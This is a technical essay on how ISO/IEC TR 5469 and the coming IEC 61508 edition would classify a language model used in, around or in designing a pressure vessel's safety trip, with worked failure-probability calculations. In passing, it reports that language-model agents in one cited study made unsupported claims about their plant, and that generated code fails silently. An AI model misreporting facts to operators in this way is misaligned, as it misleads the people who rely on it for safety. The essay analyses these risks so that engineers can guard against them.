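A language model could decide whether to close the vessel's inlet, watch the transmitters for faults, write the controller's program or only adjust the outlet valve. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, grades such uses by how directly they affect a safety function. It also grades the AI component by how far known methods can establish its safety. From the two grades, engineers can tell whether they can treat the component much like other software, need extra methods for it, or have no recognised way to justify its use.

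ISO and IEC published TR 5469 as a technical report in January 2024. The testing and certification company Nemko describes it as informative guidance, not a normative standard. It contains no requirements, so a manufacturer can follow its advice but cannot claim to comply with it. Egawa and Mariani (2022) explain in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a slide presentation on the draft, that the drafters worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI at the time, and some explicitly forbade it.

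The guidance covers three subjects:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a model that decides whether to trip the vessel
- conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control
- AI that helps engineers design and develop safety functions

Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a system needs the same level of functional safety with or without AI, so the logic in the vessel's trip keeps its allowance of 3.2 × 10⁻³.

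### Usage levels

The usage level depends on what the AI is used for, not on the kind of AI. The definitions below follow the Bureau of Indian Standards text, and the examples apply them to the vessel.

| Usage level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make the function's decisions automatically | A model decides whether to close the inlet |
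| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make those decisions | A model looks for signs that a transmitter is drifting and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the controller's program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model writes the program for a display that shows operators the pressure |
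| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model adjusts the outlet valve and so changes how often the pressure climbs |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of sufficient separation | A model on an isolated computer summarises old maintenance reports |

The boundary between A1 and A2 is less sharp than in the table, because some diagnostics matter much more than others. A certain share of the vessel's hardware failures may have to be either safe or caught by diagnostics. A fault the model misses weakens the trip if the designer counts on the model to catch some of those failures, but changes little if the model only adds a warning that no calculation relies on. ISO/IEC TR 5469 acknowledges in a note that the assessment of level A2 can change with the role of the diagnostic.

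The wording of B1 and B2 is also ambiguous. The table applies "automated decision-making" to the finished function, which is the most literal reading. The phrase could also refer to the development tool, in which case a model that writes code by itself would be B1 and one that only comments on an engineer's code would be B2.

### Technology classes

A component belongs to class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. Suppose the trip closes the inlet when

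*p* + 5*r* ≥ dangerous pressure

where *p* is the pressure, *r* is its rise per second, and 5 is the number of seconds the inlet takes to close. Simple linear functions like this one count as AI models in the broad sense that TR 5469 uses. An engineer can set the factor 5 by hand and justify it from the valve's closing time. Even if a learning program found the factor in plant records, the component could stay in class I, because an engineer could check the result afterwards.

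Class II covers components that existing standards can handle only in part, but for which engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. One example in the Bureau of Indian Standards text is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network uses images from the robot's cameras to estimate the distance to each part of the scene. Conventional software converts the distances into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if anything is too close. The text assigns the network to usage level A1, because its output can stop the robot without a person's involvement, and to class II. It gives the same grades to a network that interprets camera images for a car's protective braking.

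Class III is for components that existing standards cannot handle and whose required properties engineers have no methods to establish. TR 5469 contains no worked example of one, but a plausible candidate would be a controller that learned its behaviour by competing against another AI, in a task where nobody can say which action is right. Such systems are hard to test because there is no reliable test oracle, and engineers can compare them with a well-tested alternative only if one exists.

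The class depends on the application as well as the technology. The drafters describe their scheme as a way to consider an AI technology "for a specific application", so the same neural network could be in class II for one job and class III for another.

### Combining level and class

The main classification table in TR 5469 reduces to two rows, because the entries for levels A1 to C are the same.

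| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Engineers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Engineers need an appropriate set of requirements for the level | Nobody knew a suitable set of properties and methods in 2024 | Offline only, during development |
| D | Engineers apply the concepts of existing standards | Same | Same | Also possible in service |

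For class II, engineers have to put together the "appropriate set of requirements" themselves. They start from existing standards and add measures from the later clauses, which cover properties of AI, testing, architecture and development processes. The set may differ between levels A1 and C. Both worked examples are at level A1, so readers have less guidance for using AI at other levels.

The table gives no known set of methods for a class III model at level C, such as one that adjusts the vessel's outlet valve. This is surprising because such a model is outside the trip, and a note to the definition says that level C includes techniques whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. When developers cannot build a good test oracle for a component, TR 5469 recommends moving it to level C by separating the risks from its influence. For a class III component, moving it to level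 C is not enough, because the table gives known methods for that class only at level D.

The reason for the limit on learning is simpler. A component that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. A frozen copy of a language model meets the limit because its parameters no longer change. Some products built on such models store notes from earlier sessions, and some retrieve documents that other people can edit. These common features meet the limit only in a narrow sense, because they can change the model's answers without changing any parameter. The limit concerns teaching and learning, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not discuss these features, but the reason for the limit applies to them too. An operator who wants test results to remain valid should switch them off or freeze what the model can read.

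### The three-stage realization principle

Engineers need another way to decide whether components are good enough when existing standards cannot fully handle them. For this purpose, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages. The first is acquiring data. The second is knowledge induction, in which training and human expertise turn the data into a model. In the third, the model processes an input and produces an output.

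The engineer chooses desirable properties for each stage, such as robustness to disturbed inputs, and breaks each property down into topics, usually in the form of questions. The engineer then chooses methods for answering the questions and derives acceptance criteria from those methods. The table uses the robot's network as an example, covering verifiability (whether the network can be checked) in the output stage. The last column applies the same questions to a language model in the vessel's trip.

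| Question | Robot's network | Language model in the trip |
|---|---|---|
| What is a correct output? | Defined for each input, with measures for single pixels, whole images, image sequences and the full data set | "Close" whenever the simulated pressure passes the limit |
| What range of inputs do the tests cover? | Defined in advance | Clear for the pressure readings, unclear for the operators' log |
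| How does performance relate to existing safety standards? | Engineers map it to the criteria for safety sensors | Engineers compare the measured PFD with the allowance of 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| When is testing complete? | When it meets stopping criteria fixed beforehand | After 940 failure-free overpressures, if the tests match real use |

An overall argument then has to connect the acceptance criteria to a general principle of risk acceptance. One such principle, ALARP, requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The choice of principle can determine whether a model is acceptable. A model that used its whole allowance would give the vessel's trip a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³, which meets the company's target. The PFD with the conventional controller is 2.23 × 10⁻³, so under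 GAMAB the company could not replace the controller with that model unless the change reduced risk somewhere else.

The principle gives engineers a structure for their argument, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. For example, under the property "specifiability", the analysis of the car's camera network defines what a pedestrian looks like through a description of the data set and a policy for labelling the images. The description covers road types, weather and time of day. Two people label each image independently, and a third relabels a random 10 per cent of the data. These precautions are sensible, but engineers can't derive a failure probability from them.

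### Verification problems

Clause 9.2 lists five reasons why trained models are hard to verify. Two of them, the lack of a specification and the inability to separate the effects of risk reduction measures, also make it hard to meet IEC 61508's software requirements. A third is that the models' output seems unpredictable, even though the models are often deterministic.

Testers usually design some tests from the structure of the problem and others from the structure of the program. In conventional software the two structures roughly match, so the vessel's pressure limit has a corresponding branch in the controller's code. A neural network has no part that corresponds to the limit, which makes test coverage difficult. Testers therefore learn little about the vessel from tests based on the network's structure, and tests based on the vessel give them little information about which parts of the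 network they have exercised.

The fifth problem is drift, which can affect even a model that never changes. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a new sensor with a different bias voltage. At the vessel, the operators might start dictating their log entries instead of typing them. In concept drift, the right answer to an input changes. If the plant raised its throughput so that the pressure climbed twice as fast, a reading that once left time to wait might now require immediate closure.

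Retraining can correct drift, but at levels A1 to C it has to happen offline. Every correction is then a software modification, so engineers must analyse its effects and repeat the affected tests. The drafters advise planning for updates from the earliest stages of design, because updating safety software takes significant work. They recommend a protocol listing the events that might trigger a change to the model and the actions to take in each case.

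Clause 9.3 sets four criteria for training and test data. The data must include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, cover the reasonable variations of each, and be large and diverse enough, and the results must stay stable under variations that a person would consider equivalent. For demanding applications, an annex suggests measures such as pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values of different risk factors appears in at least one test. Suppose an engineer describes overpressures by six factors, such as the cause and the state of each transmitter, with four possible values each. That gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations but only 15 × 16 = 240 pairs of values. Each test covers 15 pairs, so a few dozen tests can cover them all. Pairwise coverage helps only with factors that the engineer can list, and nobody can list all the possible log entries.

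### The clause on statistical evaluation

Clause 10.2.5 comes closest to giving a model a failure probability. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends using the statistical distribution of an AI system's output to evaluate it for a specific application under specified operating conditions. The result is a confidence limit, not a hard upper bound on the error rate.

A reviewer can read the conventional controller's comparison and establish that, provided the hardware works, no valid reading above the limit leaves the inlet open. For a language model, passing 940 simulated overpressures supports only a confidence limit on its probability of failure, and only if the tests resemble real use.

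The clause also suggests testing rare events with serious consequences more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. This conflicts with the assumption that the tests resemble real use, unless the engineer corrects for the real proportions afterwards, but it protects against a wrong estimate of those proportions. Suppose the engineer believes operators wrongly blame the gauge in 2 per cent of overpressures. A campaign of 3,000 tests in realistic proportions would contain 60 such logs, and a campaign that tests them more often might contain 900. If the model passes every test in either campaign, the upper limits on its PFD are as follows.

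| Real share of logs that wrongly blame the gauge | Campaign with 60 such logs | Campaign with 900 such logs |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as the engineer believed | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 0.16% |

The result in the first cell comes from applying the zero-failure rule to all 3,000 tests together, because their proportions match real use. The results in the other cells come from applying the rule to each kind of log separately and weighting the results, which lowers the combined confidence from 95 per cent to about 90. The realistic campaign gives the better result if the engineer was right about the share of these logs. If the real share is 10 per cent, the realistic campaign no longer supports the allowance of 0.32 per cent, but the campaign with 900 of these logs still does.

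According to its last sentence, engineers may use this statistical information to justify components in both class II and class III. This seems to conflict with the classification table, which has no known set of methods for class III at levels A1 to C. The two passages are compatible if the statistics are one piece of evidence among several. Good test results could then support an argument for a class III component without moving it into class II.

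### Classifying a language model piece by piece

An AI system consists of several elements, and each can belong to a different class. An element is "use case independent" if it is the same in every application, such as a library of mathematical routines. The trained model is "use case dependent". The elements of a language model in the vessel's trip are classified as follows.

| Element | Class | Reason |
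|---|---|---|
| Processors | Existing hardware requirements apply | Engineers know the ways in which they fail |
| Libraries that multiply and add | I | Engineers can review and test them like other code |
| Program that loads and runs the model | I, if its developers supply the evidence | It is ordinary software, though often a complex commercial or open-source product |
| Code that picks each token and turns the answer into a valve signal | I | It is short and has a clear specification |
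| Architecture, the fixed sequence of calculations | I | Without parameters it contains little knowledge of the application |
| Trained parameters | II or III | They determine the behaviour, and people cannot read them |
| Instructions and operators' log | Depends on the parameters | Their effect has no meaning apart from the model that reads them |

The class I entries still require work. Programs for training models are usually off-the-shelf products that developers find hard to qualify for safety use. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes Nvidia's TensorRT, which runs finished models, as certified. The operator of a language model would need comparable evidence for the software that runs its model.

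The instructions given to a language model have no counterpart in the two worked examples. Even a clearly worded instruction does not count as a class I element, because its effect depends on the model's parameters.

All the elements belong in the safety analysis, including those that existing standards cover. Certifying the runtime would show that the computer multiplies the parameters correctly, but the trip still fails if the parameters lead to the wrong answer.

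### The case for class II

The best reason to place a language model's parameters in class II is that the drafters already accept neural networks there. The camera networks in the robot and the car also have parameters that nobody can interpret, and their inputs are as hard to specify as the operators' log. Neither fact put those networks in class III, so neither should be enough to put a language model there.

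The trip is also easier to test than most perception tasks because its correct answer is easier to define.

Recent results, such as Claude Opus 5.5's error-free record in the tests by Yang and Wang, also support this side. The 2024 table reflects what people knew when it was published, so new methods or models could change a component's classification.

### The case for class III

The operator of the vessel doesn't control the first two stages of the realization principle. In the car example, the developers choose the images, specify the weather and road types, and check the labels. But when a company buys access to a general-purpose model, somebody else has already collected the data and trained the model for other purposes. The company usually cannot find out which overpressures, if any, the training data contained.

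ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes two approaches to models with unreadable parameters. Engineers can extract understandable knowledge from the model, which is generally harder. If they ever succeeded completely, they could treat the model as class I. Or they can judge the model indirectly by examining how its developers built it, and most of the advice in clause 9.3 follows this approach. For a purchased language model, the first approach is not yet practical and the second depends on records the operator doesn't have. Further training on the operator's own documented data would give the operator some control over the second stage, but the original training would still shape most of the model's behaviour.

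Several of the other methods also work less well for text. The annex on testing mentions the "maximum safe radius", the largest disturbance of an input that provably leaves the output unchanged. The idea suits pixels or pressure readings, where a small change in the numbers represents a small change in the world. In a log, replacing "gauge faulty" with "gauge not faulty" is a small edit that should change the answer, while a complete rewording might leave the meaning unchanged. The lack of a good equivalent for text matters most in applications with high requirements, where the drafters expect some numerical or formal analysis of stability.

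Good results on one task also transfer poorly to other tasks, as Opus 5's did when Yang and Wang changed the form of the question. An engineer who changed the form of the trip's output would have to repeat the tests and would have no rule for predicting which other changes matter.

### Which is better supported?

Class III is better supported for a general-purpose model that reads the operators' log and makes the trip decision. Class II requires methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, and no available method can show that the tests cover the kinds of log entry that will accompany real overpressures. The opacity of the model's parameters would not by itself rule out class II, which allows opaque networks.

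The comparison with the camera networks is still a serious objection. Each of the two worked examples gives a detailed analysis of only one property, and the robot's class II grade assumes that similar analysis succeeds for the rest. If an assessor accepts that standard of evidence, a language model could meet it too. But class II would then mean only that engineers have named some methods, whether or not they work. For a component that can leave people unprotected, the stricter interpretation is safer and closer to the definition.

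A narrower design could justify class II. Suppose the operator replaces the free-text log with six fields of four options each, keeps a frozen copy of the model, and fine-tunes it on documented data. The operator could then test all 4,096 combinations of options, each with many pressure curves. However, the free-text log was the main reason for wanting a language model, and a conventional program could handle the six fields.

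At usage level A1, the vessel's owner can start assembling requirements and evidence if the model is in class II, but has no recognised route if it is in class III, whatever its score.

### The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. The committees responsible for AI and for functional safety are developing it in a joint working group, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

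| Part | Contents | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | ISO and IEC registered the project in May 2024 |
| 2 | Guidance | BSI has invited comments on the proposal |
| 3 | Examples of application | ISO and IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft on 11 April 2026 |

The specification covers the same subjects as TR 5469 and adds one, AI that helps to verify safety functions. It would therefore apply to a model that checks a controller's program as well as to one that writes it. It includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety, which matter for any model that reads the operators' log.

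According to its abstract, Part 1 is for use together with the applicable functional safety standards, so a manufacturer would still need IEC 61508 or an industry standard for the SIL, the hardware and the ordinary software. The scope covers all types of AI technology, with specific details on machine learning. The scope alone does not show whether a language model can meet the requirements, and it gives no reason to expect that a class III component will become acceptable.

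### The third edition of IEC 61508

The new edition of IEC 61508 uses the same three classes under the name "software technology classes". The drafts that IEC sent to national committees for a vote in early 2025 differ on class III.

| Draft | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, general requirements | Covered | Covered together with the additional requirements of TS 22440 | Not mentioned among the software covered |
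| Part 3, software | Covered | Named | Named |

IEC's draft scope for Part 1 is clearer than its draft entry for Part 3. The Part 1 scope includes class II, through TS 22440, and excludes class III. The Part 3 entry begins with class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon, with no verb of their own. This could mean that the software requirements apply to all three classes. It could also be left over from an unfinished edit, because two phrases in the same line run together and the definitions it refers to have different clause numbers from those in Part 1. The entry therefore doesn't establish that IEC has opened Part 3 to class III.

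Part 1 also contains an easily misunderstood note that allows the concept of a SIL to apply to hardware running software of any class, including class III. A manufacturer could therefore sell a computer suitable for SIL 2 functions, and an operator could run a language model on it, but an engineer still could not credit the model with any risk reduction.

The new edition adds little else on AI in Part 1. The summary of changes accompanying IEC's latest version lists a clarification in the scope, references to outside guidance, and requirements limited to the hazard and risk analysis. The two clauses cited for these requirements concern human factors and security. IEC's 2025 draft had nearly the same summary, which suggests the general approach has not changed since. The detailed treatment of class II therefore depends on TS 22440.

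Two changes in other parts could affect language models more directly. IEC's draft of Part 3 has a normative annex on how much confidence developers may place in offline support tools, which could include a model that writes or checks safety programs at usage level B1. IEC has also revised the Part 7 annex on "proven in use" software, with new wording, explanations and examples. This annex contains the table of failure-free demands that Ladkin and Littlewood criticised.

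As of early October 2026, IEC had not published the third edition of IEC 61508. The final votes on Parts 1, 5 and 7 are due to close on 13 November 2026. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026 and scheduled its circulation for 24 August. The 61508 Association expects the complete edition in early 2027, which fits these dates, although its page still lists the 2025 committee vote as taking place in early 2026. The final wording of the two scopes will determine whether class III software is outside the standard or subject to its software requirements. Until the third edition is published, the 2010 edition applies, and it contains no technology classes.

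## What can a model do without being credited with safety?

A language model can do useful work around the vessel's trip without a recognised way to be used in the trip itself. It could adjust the outlet valve, advise the operators when an alarm sounds, or help engineers with the hazard analysis and the controller's program. The model needs no SIL for these jobs, but each job can change how reliable the trip has to be, and a mistake in the hazard analysis can leave the plant with the wrong trip.

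### Ordinary control

Most control systems in a plant have no SIL, so analysts have to assume that they fail fairly often. IEC (2003), in the first edition of the process-industry standard IEC 61511, does not let an analyst assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. IEC 61508 has the same floor for all industries. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To…* reproduces IEC's summary of the four conditions under which a control system can stay outside the safety system:

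- The analysis allows for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ an hour.
- The company adequately demonstrates that the control system achieves the assumed rate.
- Engineers identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- It is separate and independent from every safety-related system.

The floor equals the highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a continuously operating control system is safety-related if a company claims a failure rate below the floor to show that a risk is tolerable. If the company made that claim for a model, the model would have to meet all the requirements for safety software.

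The vessel's conventional control system is already close to the floor of 10⁻⁵ an hour, because 0.1 dangerous overpressures a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. Even if a model cut dangerous pressure rises to one a century, the analyst could count no fewer than 0.088 a year. The trip's permitted PFD would rise from 5 × 10⁻³ to 5.7 × 10⁻³, which is still SIL 2, so the vessel would need almost the same trip. Fewer dangerous rises would still mean fewer shutdowns, as in the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated.

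A model that controls the pressure badly has a much larger effect on the trip. Suppose dangerous overpressures rise from 0.1 to 2 a year. The trip now acts more than once a year, which puts it in high demand mode, so its limit is a PFH. If every dangerous failure of the trip led to an overpressure that nothing stopped, the trip could fail only as often as the company tolerates such an event:

PFH = (5 × 10⁻⁴ a year) / (8,760 hours a year) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ an hour

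This is in the SIL 3 band. The demand rate does not appear in the formula, so the limit would be the same at twenty overpressures a year. IEC explicitly forbids engineers who use the hourly scale from using the demand rate or the test interval to determine the SIL.

The assumption behind the formula is slightly pessimistic, because a technician may find a failed trip before the next overpressure. If demands arrive at random *d* times a year and tests take place every τ years, the chance that a demand comes first is

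1 − (1 − e^(−*d*τ)) / (*d*τ)

With yearly tests and two demands a year, the chance that a demand arrives after the trip fails and before the next test is 57 per cent, so treating every failure of the trip as an accident overstates the danger by less than a factor of two. With 0.1 demands a year, the chance is 5 per cent, and the same assumption overstates the danger twentyfold.

The redundant trip described earlier is not good enough for the new duty. Lundteigen's failure rates give the following results.

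| | Conventional control | Model in control |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous overpressures a year | 0.1 | 2 |
| Mode of the trip | Low demand | High demand |
| Limit | PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ | PFH of 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Required level | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Redundant trip | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Result | Meets the limit | Fails about nine times too often |

The logic solver alone has a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is above the new limit. A change to equipment outside the trip would therefore require the company to install redundant controllers as well as better valves.

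A mechanical relief valve that reduced the risk by a factor of 10 would raise the trip's limit to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, which the existing trip just meets. IEC notes that a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system can together meet a SIL 3 requirement, but the two must not fail for the same reason. In IEC's example, which applies to the vessel, material that plugs the relief valve might also plug the sensors.

Restricting the model may be cheaper. Engineers will struggle to list all the foreseeable failure modes of a language model, because they cannot list all the reasons it might send a wrong command, but they can list the commands it is able to send. The analysis can treat each of these commands, sent at the worst moment, as a failure mode, and conventional limits on the outlet valve can then remove the dangerous ones. This approach also finds combinations of commands that a simple pressure controller could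 never produce. For example, a model that can both close the outlet and turn up the heating might make the pressure rise faster than the trip's designers assumed, so that the inlet could close too late even though the trip works perfectly.

The company also has to show that the model achieves the rate the analysis assumes. By the zero-failure rule, supporting a rate of two overpressures a year takes 1.5 vessel-years without an overpressure. Supporting the floor of 10⁻⁵ an hour takes 34 such vessel-years, which a company with a hundred identical vessels could accumulate in about four months.

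IEC requires plants to keep checking the real demand rate against the assumed one. For rare events, a few observations can be enough to show that the assumed rate is wrong. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, fewer than one year in 200 would have two overpressures, so two trips in one year would be good evidence that the analysis is wrong, even though the trip worked both times. The plant should restart the count after each change to the model, because the earlier record comes from a different controller.

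### Credit of up to ten

A control system can also act as a protective layer against events it did not cause. For example, it might divert the flow in time when a blockage downstream of the vessel causes the overpressure. IEC requires the risk reduction claimed for this to be below 10 if the control system does not conform to IEC 61508 or IEC 61511. A company that wants to claim more must design the control system to IEC 61511.

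The current edition of IEC 61511, from 2016, allows more than one such layer. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports a limit of two layers with a total risk reduction of 100. According to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, a company can claim two layers if the control system did not cause the event and only one if it did. Lundteigen teaches a stricter rule that gives no credit to a control system that caused the event.

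The stricter rule is safer for a language model. A conventional control system may have separate loops with separate instruments and controllers, so one loop could correct a failure in another. If one model runs both loops, a misleading log entry could make it both close the outlet and fail to divert the flow. Counting those loops as two layers is therefore hard to justify.

A model could plausibly cut the demands on the trip tenfold for events it did not cause. About 30 simulated blockages without a failure would support a failure probability below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. But the model can easily do more harm than good. If it handles nine out of ten blockages but causes two overpressures a year, demands on the trip rise from 0.1 to 2.01 a year.

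### Advice to operators

Plants often place an alarm below the trip's limit so that an operator can act first, for example by closing the vessel's inlet by hand. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly on one demand in ten. A rate of one in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care in alarm design, instructions and training, and with monitoring afterwards. If an operator's response is part of a safety function, the operator is part of the safety-related system.

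With the typical figure, the operator reduces 0.1 overpressures a year to 0.01, so the trip needs a PFD of only 0.05, which is SIL 1. This credit belongs to an operator who sees an alarm and follows a procedure. If a language model now reads the alarm and recommends an action, the operator's failure probability depends on the model too. Let *m* be the share of overpressures in which the model gives wrong advice, such as "the gauge is faulty, keep running". Let *f* be the chance that the operator fails to act after wrong advice, and *e* the chance of failure after right advice. The operator's overall failure probability is

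*m* × *f* + (1 − *m*) × *e*

The table uses illustrative values of 0.8 for *f* and 0.03 for *e*, so good advice helps the operator considerably. The last column is for a trip with a PFD of 0.05.

| Overpressures with wrong advice | Operator fails to act | Unstopped overpressures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% | 6.9% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 10.7% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% | 18.4% | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
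| Allowed | 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The model improves safety as long as it is wrong in fewer than about 9 per cent of overpressures. Above that, the operator is less reliable than the analysis has already given credit for, although nobody has changed the alarm or the trip. If the analysis relies on the best figure for the operator, one failure in a hundred, wrong advice could accompany at most 1.25 per cent of overpressures, even if the operator never failed after good advice. The agents in *Narrow and Deep* made unsupported claims about their plant much more often than that, though not every such claim would mislead an operator.

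The danger is greater if the same model also controls the outlet valve. If there are two overpressures a year and an independent operator stops nine in ten, only 0.2 a year reach the trip. The trip is then back in low demand mode with a required PFD of 2.5 × 10⁻³, which the redundant trip meets. But a model that caused an overpressure because it misread the situation will probably misread it again when it advises the operator. If its advice is wrong in 60 per cent of the overpressures it causes, the operator fails to act in 49 per cent of them. Nearly one a year then reaches the trip, and the number that get past it is more than four times what the company tolerates.

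A model that filters alarms could do even more harm than one that gives advice, because an operator cannot respond to an alarm that never appears. Plants filter alarms because a major disturbance can set off more than anyone can read. HSE describes methods such as grouping related alarms or temporarily suppressing some of them, and warns that suppressed alarms must return when they become relevant. If a model hid the pressure alarm in 5 per cent of overpressures and the operator missed one in ten of the rest, the failure probability would be 14.5 per cent.

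The guidance on credited alarms shows how a plant can use a model and still take credit for the operator's response. HSE cites the industry guide EEMUA 191, under which safety-related alarms should be independent of the process control system, unless that system is also safety-related, and should stay on view while they are active. Each alarm should have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". A model's advice is not invariant, because it can change with the wording of the log. The plant could therefore keep the pressure alarm on a separate panel with a fixed instruction to close the inlet, and let the model comment on other screens. Once the vessel is safe, the model could help with the diagnosis. An operator could still read the model's opinion and hesitate before following the fixed instruction, so training has to cover that case.

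A company that claims a risk reduction of more than 10 for the alarm must treat the alarm system and the operator together as a safety-related system with SIL 1 or SIL 2. HSE says supporting software needs the same integrity. A model whose advice the operator relies on is supporting software, so it is part of the safety function even if the company calls it an adviser.

If the company wants to keep the claim below that threshold, it can test the operators and the model together. Thirty simulated overpressures without a failure would support a failure probability below 0.1, if the operators don't know in advance which alarms are real and the simulation includes cases in which the model is wrong. For a probability below 0.01, the company would need 300.

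The people who install a model may not know that the plant takes safety credit for an alarm, or that their change could invalidate it. A specialist quoted in Control Global's *IEC 61511 second edition updates* says that plants commonly take credit for control loops and process alarms, often without telling the control engineers, who typically have no training in functional safety. Such an engineer might add a model to the alarm screen for convenience. The IEC requires the hazard and risk assessment to describe in detail any credit for human intervention, so the engineer can check it before making the change.

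### Hazard analysis

A model used only during development, at usage level B1 or B2, has no contact with the running plant. Its mistakes can still cause accidents if engineers build them into the trip, and mistakes in the hazard analysis are the hardest to notice later.

Process plants commonly use hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). Lundteigen describes a team dividing the plant into sections and combining process parameters with guide words to find dangerous deviations. For example, combining "more" with "pressure" identifies overpressure in a vessel. Her lists have four parameters and seven guide words, which gives 28 combinations for each section. A language model could quickly fill in a table of these combinations, and a reviewer could easily see whether it had skipped one, but it would be much harder to notice that it had left out one of the causes of high pressure.

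Analysts copy the severe consequences, their causes and their frequencies from the HAZOP table into the calculation that sets the SIL, so the omission would carry over. If the table omits the unexpected closure of the outlet valve, nobody calculates how often it happens, and the vessel may have no trip at all. If the table gives a frequency of 0.1 a year when the real one is 2, engineers will build a SIL 2 trip where the vessel needs SIL 3. The trip will pass every later test because the tests will check it against the wrong specification.

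Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, compared hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements written by language models with those written by experienced engineers, judging them on relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. Seldon concludes that models show promise as an aid to engineers, for example in documentation, but not as a replacement. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, applied a hazard analysis method to the use of the models themselves and found risks both in how the models behave and in how engineers interact with them. They propose validation practices and training for engineers, and say that researchers still need to test whether these measures work.

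A team can remove much of the risk by completing its own study before asking the model what is missing. The model's omissions then do no harm, because every hazard the team found is already in the table, though its false suggestions take some time to reject. If the model writes the first draft instead, a tired team may accept its list of causes and stop looking. In either case, the team must make the final decision on each row, since a persuasive wrong answer could lead them to delete a real hazard or lower its estimated frequency.

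### Tool classes and controller code

IEC 61508 has rules for offline support tools, its term for software that helps developers but cannot directly influence the safety system while that system is running. It divides these tools into three classes by how an error in the tool can affect the program in the finished system.

| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Conventional example | Language model in a similar role |
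|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the program, because the tool's output does not contribute to it | Text editor | Drafts the hazard analysis |
| T2 | Can leave a fault undiscovered but cannot create one | Tool that measures test coverage | Reviews the program or writes tests for it |
| T3 | Can put a fault into the program | Compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions | Writes the vessel's controller program |

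Developers must assess how much they rely on T2 and T3 tools and how these tools could fail. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, usually from a record of successful use, tests, or both. Without this evidence, they need effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults could cause in the finished system. Lundteigen lists certified tools as "highly recommended" at every SIL.

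Class T1 is a poor fit for a model that drafts a hazard analysis. The class has few requirements because a text editor does not influence what engineers decide, whereas a model proposes the content. IEC 61511 partly addresses this problem for process plants by requiring a functional safety assessment of the development and production tools used in any phase of the safety life cycle. The depth of the assessment depends on the tool's impact on safety, and the assessment team must include at least one senior competent person from outside the project's design team.

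A language model that writes code cannot easily meet the evidence requirement for T3, because its developers have no specification of the program it should write for a given request, and a new version may write a different one. The credit therefore has to come from checking each program. This is more practical than it would be for a compiler, whose output is machine instructions that few people can read. The model writes in the same languages as human programmers, so engineers can review each program line by line, trace it to the requirements and measure test coverage. Once a program has passed, later changes to the model and differences between runs don't affect it.

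How hard the check is depends on the programming language, and IEC distinguishes three kinds. In a fixed program language, the user only sets a few parameters, such as the range of a pressure transmitter or an alarm level. A limited variability language, such as a ladder diagram, lets the user combine predefined functions. A full variability language, such as C, can express almost any program. If the model only proposes the trip's pressure limit, a reviewer has one number to compare with the specification, but if it writes the whole controller in C, the reviewer has to look for faults that may show up only in rare conditions.

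According to a note in Lundteigen's chapter, Copilot, an AI assistant, helped produce her table tracing the high-pressure requirement through the system. An engineer can easily check such a table by comparing every line with the plant's drawings.

Unchecked code is a different matter, as the silent failures in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* showed. Suppose that a model does much better than the ones tested there and puts a dangerous fault into only 5 per cent of its controller programs, that a reviewer misses one fault in ten, and that independent tests miss one in five. The chance that a faulty program reaches the vessel is

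0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

If the same model also writes the tests, it can repeat its misreading of a requirement in both the program and the tests. Suppose half of the faults come from such misreadings and the tests miss all of them. The tests then miss 60 per cent of all faults, and the chance that the program is still faulty after testing triples to 0.003. If a faulty program misses every overpressure, this adds an average of 3 × 10⁻³ to the PFD across many vessels, almost the whole allowance of 3.2 × 10⁻³ for the logic. An engineer could not use this average in the PFD calculation for one vessel, because its program is either faulty or not, but it shows how much of the protection depends on independent checks.

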